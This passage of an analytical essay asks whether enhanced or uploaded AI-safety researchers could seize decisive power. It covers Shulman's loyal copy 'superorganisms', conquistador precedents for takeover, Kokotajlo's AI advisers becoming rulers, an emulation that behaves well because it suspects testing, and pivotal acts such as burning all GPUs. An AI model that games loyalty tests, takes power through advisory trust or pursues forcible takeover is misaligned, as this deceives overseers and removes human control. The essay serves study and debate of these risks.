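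Hanson thought Shulman was treating a cheaper way of getting work done as if it were a weapon. He said that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas firms and countries would adopt emulations to cut costs, as they do with other technologies. He saw no reason why emulation would be especially likely to produce a single winner, and he called some of Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman replied that he did not think peace impossible, but that when a winner-take-all technology is in sight, the world must either agree on treaties with inspections or trust the motives of whoever is ahead. He preferred treaties.

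Shulman's argument about seizure is stronger, because a government only has to fear that a rival government believes emulation will produce a single winner, whether or not it believes this itself. But neither man's main scenario leaves a small private group in charge. In Hanson's, competitors catch up, and in Shulman's, a state takes over and the researchers work for it, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did.

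A foreign government could attack the project, even though it could not nationalise it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper compares a state with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and no rival could safely wait for a state to gain that advantage. The same reasoning applies to a state with a large emulation project. A nuclear deterrent would discourage open attacks, but covert ones would be harder to deter. During a two-week crisis, emulations running at 100 times normal speed would have the equivalent of almost four years to plan their defence, but they could not move a data centre any faster than other people could.

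### From a technical lead to world rule

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a long lead is not enough to form a singleton. The United States had 49 months before the Soviet test and the world's largest economy, but it did not form one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann wanted it to try, and both favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government proposed a gentler method, the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes in nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he expected the other members to outvote him.

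Bostrom suggests several reasons why people who hold a decisive advantage might not use it. Governments seldom risk everything on one gamble, some leaders accept moral limits whatever the payoff, and the results of a revolution are hard to predict. A nuclear war of conquest would also have killed huge numbers of people and cost a great deal of money. But he points out that better technology could reduce these losses. A country would be much more tempted to use its advantage if it could disarm all the others without hurting anyone, or persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms. An enhanced group with superb strategists might find a way to gain power that took fewer lives and less money than war, but it would still need the machinery to carry out the plan.

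Stalin's refusal is relevant to the group too, because an offer to share power, or not to use it, is worth little to a rival who doesn't believe it. Bostrom gives another example from 1986, when Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. A group that said it wanted its emulations only for alignment would meet the same suspicion, and a bigger lead would give others more reason to act before it was too late.

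Christiano, writing in Grace's reading group, argued that small groups with a new technology usually lose to big ones, because even an advanced small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then it would account for only a modest share of world output, and with a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant, diegocaleiro, replied that a group would not have to outproduce the whole world if it could overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

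Small forces have defeated much larger ones in a few historical cases. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes how three expeditions with only a modest technological lead overcame large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses and defeated the Aztec empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

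The invaders all had local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo thinks that weapons mattered but were not enough, and that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for over a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. If Kokotajlo is right, Christiano's 10,000-fold requirement is too strict, because a group can add other people's forces to its own by taking sides in their conflicts.

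The most serious objection is that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post, citing several historians, pointed out that smallpox had devastated the Aztecs and Incas, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso's campaign is his best evidence, since plague played no part in it and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. But Afonso only wanted ports, a much smaller aim than ruling an empire, let alone the world.

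The three cases are also less independent than they look, because all three commanders came from the same part of Europe within a few decades of one another. Nor did they act purely as private groups, and Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent a great state may have helped Cortés and Pizarro to get a hearing. The commanders did not always keep what they had won. Afonso, for example, lost his post because rivals at home manoeuvred against him. The precedents show that a small group can bring down a much bigger power when that power is divided and doesn't understand the threat, but governments that had read about emulation for decades would be better prepared than the Aztecs were.

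### Advanced AI as the stronger rival

The group's lead would mean little if others already had AI that was smarter than the group. Critics of the uploading plan expect this, because AI is advancing much faster than neuroscience. OpenAI's plans also suggest it, since in October 2025 the company set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI would also compete with fast emulations in mathematics, the field where emulations would gain most from their speed. An early sign came in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Some AI systems can also write proofs that a computer can check.

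Schons's optimistic estimate puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, about twenty years after OpenAI's target. Companies often miss their targets, but the AI laboratories could be a decade late and still finish well before then. Success in a school contest doesn't show that AI can match the judgement Yudkowsky and Soares want from enhanced researchers. Still, without a halt, the first emulations would probably arrive in a world where AI systems already did most research, and the owners of those systems would be better placed to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

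Work on emulation could strengthen this rival. Bostrom warns that brain research might produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying a particular person, before it produces a faithful emulation. Such a system would not have human motives by default, and its makers might not understand how it worked. He thinks it would probably be less safe than AI that engineers designed from scratch. A safety group that raised money for brain scanning might therefore speed up a kind of AI it wanted to avoid.

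If emulations came first, they would face what Bostrom calls a second transition, from emulation to AI. He expects mature AI to be more powerful than emulations and to make them obsolete, except as a way of preserving individual people. The emulated group's lead would therefore last only until somebody built advanced AI. Fast emulations might well build it themselves. Shulman asked Hanson in 2008 whether a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person, could really fail to write a superhuman AI within a month.

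The second transition could end the group's lead or make it permanent. If a rival built powerful AI first, that AI would outclass the emulations along with everyone else. If the group solved alignment and built the first AI that reliably followed instructions, it would have something far more powerful than its own intelligence. The group may therefore have its best chance of a decisive strategic advantage if it succeeds at its task. Bostrom was unsure whether this path would be safer overall, because the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. He thought it attractive only to people who were quite pessimistic about ordinary humans managing the arrival of AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares are.

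### If governments halt AI first

Advocates plan to halt AI before anyone enhances the researchers, which would remove the group's strongest rival. But emulation needs the same advanced chips as AI, in huge numbers, so any authority able to stop large AI projects could also stop the group. That authority would have good reason to inspect the group's work, because a brain-emulation laboratory would be an excellent place to hide a neuromorphic AI project. The researchers would therefore need the authority's permission to operate, and it could withdraw that permission.

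A licence would also protect them from competition. Hanson's 2008 list of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead includes legal barriers that prevent rivals from sharing information and inputs. If the authority allowed one emulation project and banned the rest, the lag would last as long as the ban, however quickly others could copy the technique. If chips kept improving for decades during a halt, the first emulations would start on very fast machines, which would produce the sudden transition that Eckersley and Sandberg feared. The group could then have an enormous and lasting cognitive lead while the authority kept most of the coercive power.

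Biological enhancement would depend much less on computers, so control of chips would not restrain it, but it would give rivals plenty of time to respond. As an example with invented dates, suppose a country starts a reprogenetics programme in 2030 and a rival waits ten years, until tests show that the first children are unusually able. The first group would begin research at 25, in about 2056, and the rival's would follow in about 2066. The first group might solve problems that nobody else could, but it would have to turn that ability into world power within a decade, while being watched by governments that had known about its members since before they were born.

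A drug or implant that worked on adults would shorten the wait for everyone, including rivals. Bostrom expects that reaching superintelligence through biological enhancement would require many inventions and tests, backed by an industry or a national programme, and an industry is hard to keep secret. A rival could not copy an enhanced person the way it could copy an emulation, but it could hire one or buy the same treatment for its own people. By Bostrom's test, biological enhancement has a slow takeoff, and several groups would probably go through it at the same time.

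Whichever method produced it, the enhanced group would still have influence that rivals could not easily copy, because governments would rely on it to tell them when it was safe to end the halt. By the advocates' own argument, ordinary people cannot tell a real solution to alignment from an appealing but mistaken one, so the governments would have to take the group's word. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems gaining power in a similar way, starting as advisers to one human faction and ending up as its real rulers. Cortés also governed the Aztec capital for a time through its captive emperor. A group of advisers could gain great power this way without its own army or data centre, but only while the governments trusted it and had nobody else to ask.

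## Whether the group would act as one

Governments that relied on an enhanced group's advice would depend on it less once two of its members disagreed. A government that disliked the group's verdict on an alignment method could follow a dissenting member instead. Cruder kinds of power also require the group to stay united. A secret plan that involves twenty people fails if one of them talks, and a group that runs its own data centre can lose it if the engineer with the passwords changes sides.

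Members close to decisive power would also have to fear one another. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a hundred people in a position to seize power. Sixty of them could take it and shut out the other forty, but then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the hundred can foresee this, and so has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. As an illustration, a group of twenty would shrink to eleven, then to six, four, three and two, if a bare majority expelled the rest each time.

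Bostrom thinks this fear can restrain human organizations but would not restrain an AI system that is a single agent. Emulations fall somewhere in between, depending on how alike the copies stay.

### How copies could stay united

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms explains that a project could keep its emulations alike by copying them from one saved emulation, so that every copy starts with the same motives and loyalties. The project can give one copy psychological tests, put it in staged situations and monitor its software, and the results will apply to every other copy at the moment it starts. Bostrom suggests tempting the same saved mind repeatedly in different ways. No employer can do this with a human recruit, who would remember the earlier tests. Bostrom also warns that a clever emulation might guess it was being tested and behave well for that reason, and that the results become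 less reliable as the mind changes after it starts work.

Shulman's answer to such changes is to have each copy consent to its own deletion after a limited time. The project then starts a fresh copy from the tested state. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance per subjective year of breaking with the group's aims. If they all worked for 50 years, about 395 would do so. If the project instead replaced every copy after a month, fewer than one in 1,000 would break with the group before being replaced. The example assumes that each copy breaks away independently, but people who talk to one another tend to split into camps.

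Few people would agree to live for a month at a time, so the project would have to scan people who would. Shulman thinks several outlooks could lead someone to accept this. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not the same individual continues. Someone who agrees with him might think that being deleted and replaced with a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it.

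Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. But this is weak evidence about superorganisms, because the copy in the survey takes over the original person's life, whereas members of a superorganism would be asked to die for copies who already have lives of their own.

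People with a narrower view of survival might still accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Safety researchers who believe that everyone's life depends on their work seem more likely than most to do so. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will usually get most of what she wants if each cares about the other as much as about herself.

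Shulman also expects unity to make emulations more productive. A project could save a mind at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterward, which might multiply output several times. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways and keep only those that learned best. The members would not sell pirated copies of one another, so the group could protect its methods without relying on patents or courts.

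In an unregulated market, where emulations would bid up the price of hardware until their wages barely covered it, even a modest advantage of this kind would let superorganisms price everyone else out. A country that banned superorganisms might within weeks fall behind one that allowed them. A safety group could organize itself as a superorganism from the start, without waiting for this competition to play out.

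### Police, armies and a contest between two powers

Shulman imagines a state staffed by billions of copies of a single tested mind. They would serve as its army, police and administration, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. The project would replace every copy before its views could drift. Such a state could ban weapons of mass destruction or enforce a liberal constitution, but it could also become a permanent totalitarian regime. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Officials copied from one reliable mind would be much less likely to refuse, and replacing the copies would preserve bad aims as firmly as good ones.

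A first emulation project could not come close to affording the computing needed for this kind of rule. At the prices in the 2026 memo, giving every resident of a town of 10,000 a personal watcher would cost $40 million to $160 million an hour. A small group could afford loyal copies in a few important posts, but would have to fill the rest with ordinary people.

Unity would also change how a group responds to threats. Shulman imagines two powers armed with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the victim's retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own survival would have strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would see the same losses as ordinary turnover, because it could run new copies on hardware built with the spoils of the war. Recovery would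 take just over three doublings, or about ten weeks if the population doubled every three weeks, for example.

The contest assumes that the attacker cares about nobody except its copies. Safety researchers would presumably also care about the biological people living around their data centres, who have no backups. A rival could also deter a superorganism by threatening its purpose, for instance by finding and destroying every saved state. For a group of dozens, the contest is relevant mainly because it shows that threats against individual members would stop working. A government that threatened to delete them might not get any of them to confess or defect.

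Shulman concludes that emulations could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, more easily than people might expect. One superorganism could outgrow the rest, or several could unite by using mixed teams of inspectors to enforce treaties. He thinks this raises the risk of a singleton with bad values but lowers the risk of endless competition between emulations. He therefore recommends choosing, testing and training the first emulations to be benevolent. Advocates of emulated safety researchers would welcome that advice, but whoever chooses the first emulations might also be choosing the founders of a world government.

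### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered the paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He separates the argument that evolution in general favours superorganisms, because unity brings large gains and is easy to achieve, from the argument that unity would be especially easy for emulations to achieve.

Hanson counters the general argument by pointing out that loyalty is strong on small scales and weak on large ones. Teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and the parts of one brain are better integrated than the members of a family or species. He also denies that shared values are enough for coordination. He gives no example, but two drivers who both want to avoid a collision can still swerve into each other because neither knows what the other will do.

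Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file that a project could easily copy into every part of a large system. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As parts of the system adapt to their own circumstances, their values may change too, and detecting and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Even if shared values were worth those resources, he says, organizations would become only somewhat larger than they are now and would not have to grow to cover the world.

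Copies with short working lives would also learn and specialize less. Copies that worked for a long time at different jobs would each adapt to their own job, and what they learned might be hard to merge into a single mind. A project that relied on one central mind and its short-lived copies would have to choose the mind that was best on average, which might do every job worse than a specialist. Hanson has a similar doubt about testing minds for loyalty. Genes and culture have already adapted people to loyal teams, so pushing further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

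Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the new copy would start with certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He compares this to how farmers long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by other emulations, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort. He concedes that copies of one intensively trained emulation would coordinate a little better than strangers.

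### What changes for a group of dozens

Hanson's point about scale is his best objection to a world of superorganisms, but it is weak evidence that a safety group would split, since he himself says that strong loyalty is common in small teams. The point would matter more if the group tried to rule, because it would then have to manage thousands or millions of other people, most of whom would not share its aims.

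His claim that shared values don't guarantee coordination does apply to a small group, especially one that works on alignment. Yudkowsky and Christiano both want AI to go well but have disagreed in public for years about how hard alignment is. Two copies of the same researcher could disagree in the same way after a few years of working on different parts of the problem. If each thought the other's method would kill everyone, their shared concern for humanity would make them less willing to compromise.

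Specialization is a smaller obstacle. Bostrom suggests starting with one person who is good at many things and training copies for different jobs, such as accounting and engineering. The copies would differ in skills but not in talents, and a project could add variety by scanning more people. If it scanned twenty people and trained copies of each in five specialities, it would have 100 saved states to test, which seems manageable.

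The loss of learning is much more serious, because monthly resets would rule out the long, cumulative thinking that gives emulations their lead. Shulman offers a partial solution: save a new state after a mind has learned something, and make later copies from that. In a group like the illustrative one in the second section, with 50 copies of each of twenty researchers, the project could let one copy of each person live for the full 50 years and use the other 49 for short tasks. Only twenty minds would then build up long experience. They would grow apart as ordinary colleagues do, and later copies would inherit any quarrel between them. The group might end up as twenty blocs of 50 rather than 1,000 individuals with slightly different opinions.

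Copying also does not make people unselfish. Bostrom notes that if Bob is selfish, his copy will be too, but each will care about himself. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argued that emulations who all put the individual first would gain no advantage from sharing that value. A project that copied an ambitious researcher 50 times might therefore get 50 people competing for one job. Bostrom concludes that the essential feature of a superorganism is commitment to a common goal, and that common ancestry is only one way to get it. He considers the ability to create such commitment a partial solution to the control problem, his term for the problem of keeping a superintelligence to its makers' purposes. A safety group that wanted to be a superorganism would thus need a partial solution to the problem it was studying.

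Contracts could settle disputes over pay or hardware, but they would be of little use to a group trying to seize power, because no court would enforce an agreement among conspirators about who should govern what. Shulman lists political action among the activities that formal law cannot coordinate and in which self-sacrificing emulations would have an advantage. A group with more lawful plans could rely more on contracts and would have less need for the unity of a superorganism.

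### Bostrom on singletons after emulation

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* gives an early argument for why emulations might want a singleton. Bostrom worries that competition among emulations could eliminate everything that makes life worthwhile. He imagines emulations that save money by hiring specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing and finally their personal decisions. They outcompete emulations that prefer to do these things themselves, until society is rich and complex but nobody in it is conscious. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Either change could happen quickly, because a population of emulations could double in days or less.

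A single country could not prevent this by protecting its happier and less efficient minds, because it would lose ground to countries that did not. Bostrom argues that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could keep such protections in place. It could tax ruthless types of mind, subsidize others and ban the most dangerous. He also considers whether war could produce a singleton. Alliances would shift at first, but advanced minds might prove that they had committed permanently to one side, and the winning coalition would then be a kind of singleton. He thinks creating one directly would be less costly and less risky.

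Bostrom does not claim that evolution will go this way by default. Even if it would, he treats what to do now as a separate question, because a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He also does not ask a small group to take charge, since a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers would serve the purpose. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* adds that, without a world government, either strong multilateral coordination or technology that gave defenders a strong advantage could in principle stop competitive pressures from determining the future. Still, a group of emulations that believed the evolutionary argument and doubted that governments would act in time could see it as a reason to form the singleton themselves.

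In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom calls it an open question whether intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he thinks it more likely than not. He points to the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states. He adds that surveillance and mind-control technology might help a singleton form, and even make it permanently stable, while cryptography might work against centralized control.

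Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* considers how a world in which many powers already have digital minds might give way to a single power. This could happen during a second transition, from emulations to more advanced AI. Two projects might enter the age of emulation only a few days apart, too close for either to dominate. But if their researchers then worked thousands of times faster than people, a lead of a few days in the next breakthrough could be decisive. This would not happen if spying and other leaks sped up as much as research did.

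Superorganisms, groups of emulations devoted to a common goal, are another route. Bostrom thinks they would avoid much of the harm that large organizations suffer when staff pursue their own interests. Firms and states could then grow bigger than they can now. The advantage would be larger if the law forbade deleting emulations against their will, because ordinary employers would have to pay for the upkeep of obsolete workers indefinitely, while members of superorganisms would volunteer for deletion.

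Bostrom also considers unification by treaty. Digital minds might be able to verify one another's promises, which would make it easier to agree on a common enforcement agency. But they might also be able to commit to demands they could not withdraw, and two powers that each insisted on most of the gains would never reach an agreement. They might then fight until one side won and formed a singleton, or fight indefinitely.

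He leaves open whether emulation would on balance unite the world or divide it. But he suggests that the uncertainty itself makes a singleton more likely, because so large a change could allow political arrangements that aren't possible today. This is reasonable, since a world that starts with many powers can move towards having one, but it doesn't make any particular group more likely to form the singleton. A government that took over an emulation project could also use Shulman's methods to copy the most obedient researcher, leaving the others in storage, so that the copies would act as one on the government's behalf.

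### Colleagues who remain separate people

A project could not save, test and restart biologically enhanced researchers. They would have separate careers and reputations, and many would have families. If they came from reprogenetics, they would have grown up in different homes and perhaps in different countries. A researcher who felt overlooked could leave for a university or a foreign laboratory and take what they knew with them.

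Higher intelligence might help such people agree, because they would notice their own errors sooner. It might also make them better at defending a position they had taken for other reasons, or at hiding their plans from one another. Nobody has studied people of that ability, and the record of talented people who share a concern for safety is not very encouraging. In 2021 former employees of OpenAI, many of them worried about the dangers of AI, founded Anthropic, and the two companies now compete to build the most capable systems.

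The enhanced group would become more divided over time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the work to take years or decades, so the group's first leaders might retire before it was finished. Their successors would have chosen the work for their own reasons, and the founders' children might not choose it at all. A group of emulations could keep the same leaders as long as it had the hardware, though those leaders might also change a good deal over 50 subjective years.

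### What factions would do with the power

Whether a split would disperse the group's power depends on what each faction could do without the other. Biologically enhanced researchers would rely on outsiders for money, laboratories and political support. If they split, the factions would have to compete for that help, and governments could compare what each told them. A faction that feared defeat could also publish the group's methods. All of this would disperse power, though a government that recruited one faction might gain a research lead over other governments.

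A split among emulations would more easily become a struggle for control. A faction that escaped with the saved minds, the software and enough hardware would have everything it needed to rebuild the group. It could also make as many copies of its own members as the hardware allowed, so control of the machines would matter much more than votes. Each side would have a reason to act first. Outsiders might have no time to intervene. If the emulations ran at 100 times normal speed, a quarrel that began on a Friday evening would have lasted more than eight months for them by the time the office opened on Monday.

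Even if a contest broke out within the group, power would not necessarily return to the people who had it before. After the conquest of the Inca empire, Francisco Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro fought over the city of Cuzco. One of Pizarro's brothers had Almagro executed in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro three years later. The Incas rebelled during these years but never recovered their empire, and the Spanish crown eventually took control from the conquerors. A quarrel within an emulated group might similarly benefit the state that owned its data centres, if that state could act before one faction won.

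## Whether the group's purpose calls for decisive power

Pizarro and Almagro fought over Cuzco because they had come to Peru to get rich and rule. Safety researchers would want a solution to alignment, and if they could publish one, they would not need to dominate anybody. The fourth premise is that publishing would not be enough, so the group would have to use its power to make the world safe. People who believe this usually talk about pivotal acts.

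### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital is a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. Its page *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use it for actions that decisively secure a good outcome from advanced AI or make one far more likely. They once called equally large catastrophes "pivotal" too, but found they needed a separate word for the good events.

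The definition is deliberately strict. Under a looser one, someone could call a paper on robot trucks pivotal by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start AI arms races. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Most useful alignment research achieves, at best, the smaller kind of improvement.

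A pivotal act is also different from a takeover. A dictator who conquered the world and let AI companies carry on as before would have taken over without performing a pivotal act. Arbital lists powerful human enhancement as a potential pivotal act, and enhancing a volunteer doesn't involve conquering anyone. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

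Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, uses "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean an act that stops other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky expects five other projects to be able to build such a system within two years of the first. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI. He does not recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. He also denies that there are weak pivotal acts, meaning ones an AI could perform without being powerful enough to be dangerous.

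A pivotal act in this narrow sense would take something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Arbital's broader definition has no such requirement.

### Creating the researchers and what they do next

In one of Arbital's examples, the operators of a limited AI, which is not allowed to model human minds in detail, tell it to build a device for scanning brains. They use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of work takes less than four days. Arbital counts this as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. They would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, and would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

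In this example, the operators perform the pivotal act by creating the uploads, before the uploads have done anything to anyone. The uploads might later perform a pivotal act themselves, for example by shutting down dangerous AI projects, but that would be a separate decision needing its own justification.

These two roles are easy to confuse, but creating the researchers does not determine what they will do afterward. Calling their enhancement a pivotal act does not imply that they plan to attack chip factories, nor is the whole plan free of coercion just because enhancing volunteers coerces nobody.

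Advocates have often been vague about what the group would do. In an online exchange headed *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, one participant recalled a proposal to upload aligned people who would think for 1,000 subjective years "and hopefully figure something out". At the speed in Arbital's example, that would take about five weeks. The uploads might then publish a theory that anyone could use, or try to persuade governments to adopt a plan. They might also run thousands of copies to watch the world's AI projects and disable the dangerous ones, which is the only one of these options that would require force.

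### Enforcing the solution or handing it over

If the group finds a method for building advanced AI that reliably does what its makers intend, other people could still ignore the method and build an AI that doesn't. *AGI Ruin* raises the same problem for harmless AI systems, since building one does not stop a rival from building a dangerous one six months later. Unless the method spread by itself, the group would have to either force everyone to use it, which would take something near a decisive strategic advantage, or hand it to institutions able to enforce its use.

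Developers might voluntarily adopt a method that was cheap and made AI work better. Most early neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid to calculate the output of each artificial neuron. Researchers took decades to discover and popularize the ReLU, a much simpler function that works much better, and engineers switched to it without being forced. Yudkowsky imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas like this, and thinks people could use it to build an aligned superintelligence in about six months.

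An enhanced group might be able to write such a textbook. Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts does not rule this out, because it assumes that the people trying to prevent a disaster are about as capable as those who might cause one. Publishing the textbook would be pivotal in Arbital's sense and would require no power over anyone. But every developer would have to recognize that the ideas were right and apply them correctly.

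If the method is expensive or burdensome, some developers will refuse to use it. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe without the method and no chance with it. If nobody adopts it, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 65%. If nine adopt it, the cumulative chance takes ten years to reach the same figure. Persuading nine out of ten therefore gains a lot of time, but somebody still has to stop the tenth. The method might also delay the developers who use it. If it adds three years to a project and a careless rival is only two years behind, the rival will finish first.

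Stopping a determined refuser could require enormous power. A critic in the same online exchange argued that if a team melted the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. The critic concluded that the team would need to be able to defeat every army and would probably have to become the government itself. Another participant replied that military power was not strictly necessary, because an AI might win people over with propaganda or release tiny machines that kept destroying GPUs. The critic answered that ruling through propaganda is still ruling, and that people would find ways around the machines. The critic seems right, because an act that ends the danger for good has to keep working despite people's attempts to undo it.

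The group would face the hardest choice if publishing its method helped people do harm. For example, a method that made AI obey its operators would also work for a dictator. An emulation project would also have to guard its brain scans, which could help others build neuromorphic AI.

The group would then have to keep its method secret from most of the world while making sure that everyone who built advanced AI used it. It could do both only if a few trusted organizations did all the building. Somebody would have to choose those organizations and stop everyone else from building advanced AI. If the group chose them itself, it would be deciding who held power after advanced AI arrived, even if it never gave anyone an order.

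### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, argues that merely planning a forcible pivotal act does harm. He considers an AGI team that intends to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening them. The team would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions would not want to work with it. As the team grew, its members would know one another less well and might suspect each other of disloyalty. Once it had powerful technology, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could stop it or defend themselves. Rivals would also hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety and take more risks to finish first.

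Critch was writing about AI companies, but much of this applies to an enhanced group. Rivals would probably fear the group even more, because they would struggle to judge how close it was to success. The danger from inside is smaller for a few dozen people who know one another well. Still, researchers willing to break the law for the greater good might also be willing to act against their colleagues for the same reason.

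A simple game shows how a planned pivotal act could start a race. *Claim*, a short post on pivotal acts and races, considers two equally capable sides that each decide whether to pursue AI aggressively. Whoever builds the first friendly AI immediately controls all other AI development. The post's author did not check its results carefully, but the basic case is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that racing brings a 40% risk of catastrophe, whether one side races or both do. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each side, winning is worth 1, seeing the other side win is worth −0.5, and the status quo is worth 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. With these invented numbers, one side's average results are:

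| This side's choice | The other side races | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| Hold back | −0.7 | 0 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −0.25, although both would prefer the status quo. If winning brought less control and was worth only 0.5, neither side would gain by starting a race, though each would still join one the other had started. A large prize for finishing first therefore makes restraint harder.

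An enhanced group with a long lead would have no equal rival. The race would more likely happen earlier, between countries trying to create such a group first.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first group to build safe AGI must therefore stop the others by force. He argues that long before the group has AGI, it can show surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He even supports developing tools that could destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, as long as AGI developers are not the ones planning to build them.

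Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes how many institutions might bring about a pivotal change together. He imagines an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. A single institution that imposed this system on the world would be performing a pivotal act, but if states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it, they would be taking part in what he calls a pivotal process. He does not claim that such a process would succeed, but he thinks it would be safer, because the world would change one piece at a time, and easier, because nobody would look like a lone conspirator.

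### Replies from people who expect coordination to fail

In a reply to the follow-up, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to cooperate. He explained that he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, which can be less obvious when a plan is vague.

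Another commenter thought the emitters would amount to missiles, and asked whether the system in the United States would fire one if it wrongly detected a rogue AI in China. Dividing the work among many institutions affects who can order coercion and how many institutions have to agree, but it does not remove the need for coercion.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that governments would act even if they saw the danger. He pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He argued that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth believed that aiming to act alone made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions. Critch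 replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without accounting for the fear and panic it would cause beforehand.

Wentworth is right to ask for a comparison, but he gives no evidence for such a large difference. The failure to ban gain-of-function research is only one example, and governments might respond differently to a technology that threatened everyone at once. The critic's point about armies suggests that acting alone is much harder than Wentworth thinks. Critch's approach depends on outsiders listening in time, which nothing guarantees. One commenter said that people who favour pivotal acts are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not committing a fallacy.

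Another commenter proposed a compromise, in which a group with less technical ability needs more political ability and vice versa. Critch liked the idea and added that technical ability does more to help a group act alone, while political ability does more to help it act with other people's consent. Enhancement would give safety researchers a great deal of technical ability but might give them little political ability, so a group that found politics slow and frustrating could be tempted to rely on technology alone.

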